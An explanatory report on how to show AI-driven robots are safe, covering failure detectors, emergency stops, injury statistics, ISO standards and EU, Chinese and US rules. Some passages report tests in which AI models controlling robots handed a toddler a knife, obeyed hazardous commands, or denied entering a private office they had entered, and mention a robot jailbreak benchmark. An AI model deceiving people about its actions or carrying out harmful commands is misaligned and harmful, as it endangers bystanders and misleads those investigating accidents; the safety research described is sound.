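The survey lists the measures that matter for a failure detector: how many failures it catches, how often it raises a false alarm and how early it warns. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance when failures are rare. If a robot fails in 50 of 1,000 attempts, a detector that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successes will flag 45 failures and 95 successes, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false. Staff who respond to false alarms all day may start to ignore the detector.

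A team can control the false-alarm rate with conformal prediction. For example, the team might record the highest alarm score in each of 99 successful attempts and set the threshold at the 90th lowest. A new successful attempt then has at most a 10% chance of setting off the alarm, as long as it comes from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones. The method doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, and the guarantee no longer holds when the robot moves to an unfamiliar kitchen.

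General vision-language models can also detect problems while a robot works. Google reports that its planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, now uses video to spot spills, slips and misaligned parts during a task. When asked to find a key moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. If a robot pouring 50 millilitres a second stopped that late, it would pour almost 50 millilitres too much, enough to overflow a nearly full cup.

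A detector that learns from success labels will also treat a collision as normal if the attempt counted as a success.

### Judging whether an instruction is dangerous

If a robot's distance limit lets it hand things to people, that limit won't stop it from handing a knife to a toddler. To recognise the danger, the system has to understand what a knife is and who is asking for it. General AI models have this knowledge, but they don't always apply it when they control a robot.

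*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text, but did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot, often because they misunderstood what was around them. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office when it knew or suspected that it had, which would matter to anyone relying on a robot's account of an accident. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use.

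Tests on physical robots also found few refusals. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a benchmark in which three AI models controlled real two-armed robots and were given five deliberately hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals. *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (King's College London) describes a study of everyday scenarios in which every model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm.

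Google DeepMind has built several tests of this ability. One of them, *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, turns written scenarios into realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes dangerous, then checks whether a model recognises the risk and steps in. Google DeepMind also trained models to reason explicitly about the limits of a particular robot body, such as the heaviest load it can lift.

ASIMOV-Agentic, which the company introduced with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, tests a planning model that directs a robot by calling other software, including the VLA that moves the arms. According to Parada, the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. Jang and colleagues' VLAs often carried out a different task when the requested object was missing, and a planner that can predict whether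 a task is possible could prevent this.

Google also published a safety report on Gemini Robotics 2. The company says that in its own tests, ER 2 outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also says ER 2 halted a humanoid when someone was close and restarted the work only when the area was clear. Scoring better than other models is a sign of progress, but buyers would also need to know how often the robot fails to stop for someone.

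Google DeepMind doesn't claim that these abilities guarantee safety. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the newer model's documentation, tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Taken literally, that would exclude a good deal of work near people.

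People may also try to talk a robot into doing harm. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark for such attempts. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, one of the company's general models, resisted 99.5% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, someone who tried 100 times would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. A force limit in the low-level controller would still apply if an attempt succeeded.

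Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If three independent safeguards each miss one hazard in ten, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if a planner, a failure detector and a distance filter all use the same camera, one smear on its lens could disable all three.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

An emergency stop on a factory arm usually cuts the power, but a two-legged robot without power would fall on whatever or whoever is below. Freezing can be dangerous too. An arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a counter may hold it there, and a robot that freezes while holding a pan of oil over a lit burner leaves the oil heating.

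One alternative is a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled stop before cutting the power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that Digit's emergency switch leaves the motors powered until the robot has come to a gentle stop without falling. But the robot still moves during a controlled stop, and Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* points out that returning to a neutral stance can be risky if the robot is holding an object, standing on a slippery floor or surrounded by people.

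Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, measured when such a stop would work. They gave a Unitree G1 a fixed stopping routine that brings it upright with its arms in a default position. For each state $x$ of the robot, they defined

$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr(\text{the robot reaches that stance in time, without a fall or forbidden collision})$$

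The robot's job was to take an object from a conveyor cart, walk to another area and put it down. The researchers recorded its movements, loaded moments from the recordings into a simulator and triggered the stopping routine at each one. The simulated stop failed at about 35% of the moments they sampled evenly from the real robot's recordings. Most problems occurred while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. Its legs stayed still, but its arms hit something while moving to the default position because the routine didn't account for the surroundings.

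The team then trained a network to predict from the robot's state whether a stop would work. An alarm could warn an operator or trigger the stop early, while stopping was still safe. The researchers could make the network more or less cautious, and they got these results in simulation.

| Unsafe states caught | False alarms in safe states |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | 38.0% |
| 98.4% | 21.4% |
| 96.5% | 11.7% |
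| 94.1% | 6.4% |
| 89.1% | 3.2% |
| 81.5% | 1.1% |

On five new recordings from the real robot, the network detected 94.1% of unsafe states but also raised false alarms in 30% of safe ones, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would get little done. In simulation, it detected 88.8% of unsafe states on the default floor but only 74.7% when the researchers raised the friction, because a foot that grips too well can tip the robot over when it brakes.

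Sun and colleagues argue that catching more than 99% of unsafe states meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial reliability grade. That figure comes from simulation, and the monitor missed 5.9% of unsafe states in recordings of the real robot's movements. The stops that would have failed in those recordings were also determined in simulation, so the test doesn't show how often the physical robot would have fallen.

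### Robots that kneel or call for help

Until recently, Agility Robotics didn't trust the controlled stop on its Digit robot to protect people standing next to it. The company's *Built for the Real World* explains that on-site staff also had a control pendant and the robot stopped if it lost communication, but Agility still kept every robot in the field behind physical barriers.

Its newer model, Digit 5, is meant to work in the same space as people, at a safe distance. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that the robot continuously watches for people and avoids them, stops or drops to its knees, depending on how they approach. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, so losing power is less dangerous to anyone nearby. But kneeling takes time and clear floor, and the robot may first have to lower a load of up to 50 pounds (23 kg). All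 three responses also depend on the sensors detecting the person in time.

When a robot can't find a safe action, it can hand over to a person, as Weave's laundry robots do with remote specialists. This works well for a badly folded shirt, which can wait. But a remote worker looking after 20 other robots may need half a minute to work out what is happening, and a pan of smoking oil may catch fire in that time. A cooking robot would therefore have to turn off the burner and move the pan to a heatproof surface before calling for help, and those movements need as much testing as the cooking itself.

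## How can anyone show that such a robot is safe enough?

A robot's success rate is a poor guide to how often it will hurt someone. A coffee robot may serve every drink and still scald a customer once a month. A company would have to count injuries to measure the danger directly, but a robot safe enough to sell should cause so few that most tests will record none.

### What hours without an injury prove

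A test with no injuries still limits how dangerous the robot can be. If injuries happen independently at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ an hour, the chance of getting through $n$ hours without one is

$$P(\text{no injuries}) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the test:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

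The espresso robot ran for 13 hours. If it hurt nobody, its true rate could still be as high as 0.23 injuries an hour.

| Hours without an injury | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 13 (the espresso run) | One injury every 4 hours |
| 69 (roughly Sunday's home trial) | One every 23 hours |
| 10,000 | One every 3,300 hours |
| 3 million | One every million hours |

People expect a coffee robot to injure someone less often than every four hours because they know its weight, speed and surroundings. The 13 hours are far too few to justify that confidence.

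To collect 3 million hours, 1,000 robots would have to run nonstop for 125 days. If they injured one person in that time, the company would need about 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim. Even one injury per million hours may be too many for a popular product, because at that rate a million home robots working two hours a day would injure two people daily.

Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that autonomous vehicles would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. That would have taken existing test fleets tens or even hundreds of years.

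The calculation also assumes that the test resembles ordinary use, that someone records every injury and that the robot doesn't change. Independence is especially doubtful, since robots running the same software share the same faults. Suppose one home in 100 has a glass door that the robot's cameras can't see. If a company tests in 20 homes, there is an 82% chance that none of them has such a door, and running the robots there for longer won't reveal the problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how to make cautious claims when test results may depend on one another.

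### What engineers know beforehand

Companies inspect a robot's design and test its parts before they test it in operation, so they already have some evidence about its safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines such evidence with hours of operation through conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor starts with the beliefs they can justify before the operational test, makes cautious assumptions about the rest, and updates the result as safe hours accumulate.

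How safe a robot seems after testing depends heavily on how safe it was thought to be beforehand. As a simplified example, suppose a robot is either good, causing 0.1 injuries per million hours, or bad, causing 1 injury per million hours. After $n$ million hours without an injury, the odds that it is good are $e^{0.9n}$ times the odds before testing.

| Initial confidence that the robot is good | Injury-free hours needed to reach 95% |
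|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |

Good engineering evidence can therefore save years of robot testing, but an assessor who overrates that evidence will stop testing too soon. A reliability researcher makes a similar point about cars in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, arguing that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

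### Why retraining weakens old evidence

Retraining changes the policy, so earlier operating hours measure only how the old policy behaved. If a company with 1,000 robots retrains every 30 days, each version runs for at most 720,000 hours. Even if no one is injured in that time, this shows only that the version causes fewer than about 4.2 injuries per million hours.

The old version's hours are still some evidence of safety if the company can show that the new version is no more dangerous. Suppose the company is 95% sure that the old version met its target and 90% sure that the new one is at least as safe. In the worst case, it can be only 85% sure that the new version meets the target. Another update with the same 90% confidence would lower this to 75%.

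That 90% is hard to justify by comparing success rates, because versions with similar scores can still behave differently, as the three retrained kitchen models did when they had no task. Evidence about parts that retraining doesn't change, such as the brakes or a fixed force limit, remains valid as long as the new policy doesn't use them in a very different way.

### Getting evidence from fewer hours

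A company can save time by testing dangerous moments directly instead of waiting for them. The injury rate is the number of such moments per hour multiplied by the chance of injury in each one.

Suppose someone puts a hand in the arm's path once every 1,000 hours. To keep injuries from this hazard below one per million hours, the robot must hurt the hand in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. About 3,000 trials with a dummy hand and no harmful contact would support the claim that it does. At one trial a minute, these would take 50 hours, whereas waiting for 3,000 real cases would take 3 million. This method works only if the company knows how often people reach in and the dummy hand moves the way people's hands do.

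Simulation can supply more of these moments. If a child runs past the robot once in 10,000 attempts, engineers can put the child into half of all simulated attempts and then weight each collision by 0.0002 to correct for the extra encounters. If the robot hits the child in 1% of encounters, the true rate is one collision per million attempts, which engineers could measure from tens of thousands of simulated attempts.

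This calculation gives the injury rate in the simulator, where children move as programmers expect and contact forces can be badly wrong. A company can check the simulator by repeating a few hundred of the same tests with a real arm and a dummy. Close agreement between the results doesn't prove that the simulator includes every important hazard.

Engineers can also search for failures by moving lamps, blocking cameras or giving absurd instructions. A single dangerous result can show that a robot isn't ready. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence that it is safe, since the engineers may have looked in the wrong places. The failures they do find don't show how often the robot would fail in ordinary use, because the engineers chose unusual conditions.

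Polished demonstrations have the opposite bias. Koetsier (2026) argues in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that they show what a robot can do under ideal conditions, but not how it handles the rare, ambiguous situations that determine whether it is safe.

Near misses are more common than injuries, so a company can estimate their rate sooner. If there were reliably 100 near misses for every injury, 30,000 hours without a near miss would support the same claim as 3 million hours without an injury. But the ratio can change. A robot that usually brakes late produces many near misses, while one that sometimes fails to detect people may hit someone without any near misses beforehand.

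Engineers can save the most work by relying less on the policy for safety. If a simple, separate layer limits force and stops the arm near people, they can inspect and test that layer thoroughly while the policy's large network continues to change. They still have to show that the layer works when the policy behaves badly. Industrial safety standards take much the same approach.

### What the robot standards require

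Standards are usually voluntary, but following them is often the easiest way for a manufacturer to show that it has met its legal duties. The main robot standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. As Posch explains, part 1 is for robot manufacturers and part 2 deals with complete systems and their integration. The 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011 and took nearly eight years, according to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. It added explicit requirements for functional safety (the reliability of the controls that protect people), collaborative robots and cybersecurity.

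Part 1 treats a robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025). An arm holding a knife poses different risks from the same arm holding a sponge, so someone has to assess the finished installation. The standard doesn't apply in places accessible to the public, children or adults who aren't working, so it doesn't cover homes.

For robots that may touch workers, the 2025 edition adopted force limits from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. The limit for a hand is 140 newtons for steady pressure and 280 newtons for a brief impact. The 10 kg arm in the earlier example would stay under 280 newtons only if it hit the hand at less than about 0.32 metres per second.

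These limits come from measurements of when adults begin to feel pain, so they don't apply to children. The limit for a steady force on an adult's abdomen is 110 newtons. When a humanoid robot kicked a boy in Xinjiang, the force may have been about 100 newtons.

If the robot is meant to avoid contact instead, it has to stop before a person can reach it. The required distance is roughly

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + c$$

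Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, usually taken as 1.6 metres per second, and $v_r$ is the robot's. The system takes $t_r$ to react and $t_s$ to stop, and the arm travels a distance $d_s$ while braking. The allowance $c$ covers measurement errors and the person's reach.

Suppose an arm moving at half a metre per second needs 0.3 seconds and 7.5 cm to stop. With a 20 cm allowance and a dedicated sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the required distance from a person is just under a metre. If stopping depended on π0.7, which may take 0.54 seconds to respond, the distance would be about 1.9 metres, and the robot would hardly ever be allowed to move in a small kitchen.

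A safety function must also be reliable enough. SIL 2, the grade mentioned earlier, requires a function in constant use to have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and a function that is rarely needed to fail at most once in 100 demands. These limits describe hardware faults best, because a camera system can have flawless electronics and still fail to recognise a person under a blanket.

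Home robots come under ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and a new edition will extend this to service robots in personal and commercial use. According to ISO, the new edition was a final draft awaiting formal approval in June 2026. The draft sets requirements for physical contact between people and robots, and adds information on functional safety.

Industrial standards have not covered balancing robots. According to the proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industry. ISO limits the new standard to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and leaves out robots that carry dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid.

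| Standard | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their installations | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots, including home robots | Final draft in June 2026; the 2014 edition is the one it will replace |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industry | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft in April 2026, according to ISO |

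*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lagged behind the technology and that researchers had studied them less than physical safety.

Limits on force and distance suit learned controllers well because they apply to the arm's movement whatever software commands it. The risk assessment is harder to adapt because an integrator can list what might go wrong when a robot packs known products at one table, but a home robot that accepts any spoken request has no fixed job to assess.

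### European law

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor. Two of these are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

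The category depends on what the learned software does. A neural network that stops the arm when it detects a person performs a safety function, but one that only folds shirts, with a conventional force limit and a certified sensor in place, generally doesn't. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety layer, where ordinary software is also easier to check.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could also cover networks that developers train and then freeze. Intertek (2025), a company that sells certification services, favours the broader reading because a frozen network's behaviour still comes from learning and can be hard to predict. The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving" better, but it would exempt most of the neural networks now in use from outside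 assessment.

Official guidance hasn't settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the group writing the EU's guide had approved chapters on topics like vibration and cybersecurity by November 2026, but had not agreed on the part about AI safety functions. The EU's guide won't be legally binding even when it is finished.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) forbids control systems with self-evolving behaviour from making a machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Its software-based safety systems must record data about their decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for one year. The risk assessment must cover foreseeable misuse and any hazards that could arise as the system evolves in the way the manufacturer intended.

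The rules on updates fit the statistics of retraining less well. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it increases the danger, and it requires new protective measures. Planned monthly retraining may therefore not count, even though it makes much of the old operating evidence less relevant. The manufacturer must still keep the machine compliant with the safety requirements.

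It may also be unclear whether the regulation covers home robots. It excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, but doesn't define "household appliance". A laundry-folding humanoid with Wi-Fi could arguably be one, although its risks are very different from those of a toaster.

The EU AI Act adds rules for high-risk AI, but after a change in July 2026, most of its technical duties no longer apply directly to machines. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including rules on risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

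| Date | What changes in the EU |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules cover products sold from then on |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties apply to listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | They apply to high-risk AI in regulated products; the AI requirements for machinery must apply by then |

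For about 18 months, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the AI requirements that the Commission still has to add. Its general safety requirements, including those on self-evolving systems, will apply throughout.

The AI Act also defines a safety component more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that AI used only for convenience or performance doesn't count, but AI whose failure would endanger people still does. A cooking policy could meet that definition even if nobody designed it as a safeguard. But it would be high-risk as a component only if the robot also belonged to a product category that requires outside assessment, and a robot with a conventional safety layer may not.

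### Rules in China, the United States and Britain

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry (MIIT) proposed writing nine mandatory national standards, including ones on the electrical and mechanical safety of humanoids, and invited comments until 9 December, according to its *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). These are plans to draft standards, so manufacturers don't yet have new limits to meet.

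The ethics standard in the same package would require robots to keep reminding people that they are robots, and to get a user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). Each robot would carry a unique code that nobody can alter, which could help investigators identify it after an accident. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that a separate draft guideline calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading robots' abilities.

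The United States relies more on general duties and voluntary standards. Federal law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and consumer-product law requires companies to report dangerous defects. ANSI, the American standards institute, publishes R15.08, a standard for industrial mobile robots that gained a part on users' responsibilities in 2026. A company that ignores such a standard may find it hard to argue later that it took reasonable care.

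Great Britain's machinery rules date from 2008 and still follow the older European directive. Its workplace law requires employers to protect staff and others affected by their work. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers update product rules. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules for goods.

### Who pays after an accident?

Liability law applies after harm has happened, but it also affects how much evidence companies collect beforehand. In the United States, injured workers usually receive compensation through their employer's insurance and can't sue the employer for negligence, so they often sue the robot's maker instead. A machine killed Robert Williams in 1979, and its manufacturer paid damages to his estate in a settlement many years later, as Posch recounts.

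Several companies may help make a robot that learns its tasks. For example, one builds the arm, another trains the general model and a third adapts it to laundry. A remote worker may also take over at times. If the robot burns a customer, each party can blame another's hardware, data or instructions.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some of these claims easier. It treats software as a product, and both the manufacturer and the maker of a defective component can be liable. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects introduced by updates under their control. A court can presume a defect if the case is too complex for the injured person to prove one without excessive difficulty and the person shows that a defect is likely.

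The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep safety-decision data so they can show regulators that a machine complies, but only for one year. An injured person generally has three years to bring a claim under the directive, so a manufacturer that keeps no other records may be unable to explain an older accident.

Insurance and compensation don't show that a robot is safe. A company can afford to pay for occasional burns if each robot earns enough, so liability works better as an added incentive than as a replacement for safety requirements.

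### Is a certified safety layer enough?

There is a good case for certifying only the safety layer. Engineers can measure a force limit in an afternoon, but nobody can predict every movement by inspecting the policy's billions of parameters. The layer also stays the same when the company retrains the policy. If the layer blocks every dangerous movement, an assessor doesn't need to know why the policy produced one.

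Some harmful actions involve no dangerous movement. A robot can hand a toddler a knife, or pour bleach into a drinking glass, without exceeding any limit on force or speed. Researchers call the ability to avoid such harm semantic safety, because it depends on what objects and requests mean. *HazardArena* (2026) is one benchmark that tests vision-language-action models for it.

A layer that checks one action at a time can also miss danger that develops over several steps, as the title of *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests. For example, a robot could carry a pan of hot oil into a crowded corner through a series of individually safe movements, then have no safe place to put it down.

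Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit goes further and argues, in Koetsier's account, that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something earlier in its decision-making has already gone wrong. Cass wants companies to show that they learn continuously from failures in use. iMerit has a commercial interest in that kind of data work, and continuous learning would also mean frequent retraining. But the argument suggests that companies could usefully record a near miss each time the safety layer has to step in.

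Supporters of the safety-layer approach can answer that the robot's task should be restricted too. A packing robot that never encounters a knife doesn't need a safeguard against handing one to a toddler. This works in a warehouse, where the company controls which objects reach the robot. In a home, a rule against handing knives to children requires software that recognises both. That software performs a safety function, so if it uses machine learning, it needs the kind of evidence that the simple layer was meant to make unnecessary.

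Testers can collect such evidence for one hazard. Suppose children ask a robot for a knife 100 times per million hours, and every handover leads to an injury. To keep these injuries to at most one per million hours, the robot must comply with no more than 1% of requests. About 300 varied tests without a handover could support that claim. Haiku 5.5 handed over the knife in 30 of 100 simulations, which is far above the 1% limit.

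The amount of testing grows quickly with the number of hazards. If 50 equally common hazards had to share the same limit of one injury per million hours, each would need about 15,000 successful tests, or 750,000 in all. At one minute per test, one robot would take nearly a year and a half. Simulation could run the tests much faster, but it would not reveal a hazard that nobody had listed.

A certified safety layer is therefore nearly enough when a company controls the task, the objects and who comes near the robot. A general home robot needs more, although the layer is still the best protection against the robot striking or crushing someone.

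### Putting the evidence together

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into one argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Each claim needs its own evidence and a list of changes that would require checking it again. In 2021 Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building such cases for machine-learned components. The main claims for a robot that makes coffee behind a café counter might look like this.

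| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The arm can't press or strike too hard | Force measurements with the real tools; inspection of the low-level controller | A new gripper or a heavier load |
| The arm stops before it reaches a person | Trials with different body sizes, clothing and lighting | A moved sensor or a new counter |
| Stopping doesn't create another danger | A forced stop at every stage, including while the robot holds hot coffee | A new machine or recipe |
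| The task itself doesn't cause harm | A hazard list; tests with loose portafilters, leaks and wrong instructions | Retraining, or new objects |
| Remaining injuries are rare enough | Hours of use, near misses and a count of how often the safety layer steps in | Retraining, or a different kind of site |

If the café's supplier retrains the policy to handle a taller cup, the force-limit tests mostly remain valid, but the supplier has to repeat the task tests and restart the count of injury-free hours. It should also check that the cup doesn't block the sensor or change what happens when the robot stops.

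The maker of a general home robot would struggle most with the fourth claim, because every new request can add a hazard. The maker could begin with a short list of permitted chores and objects, and add new ones only after testing each. In its first year, such a robot might be allowed to fold towels but not to handle kitchen knives.
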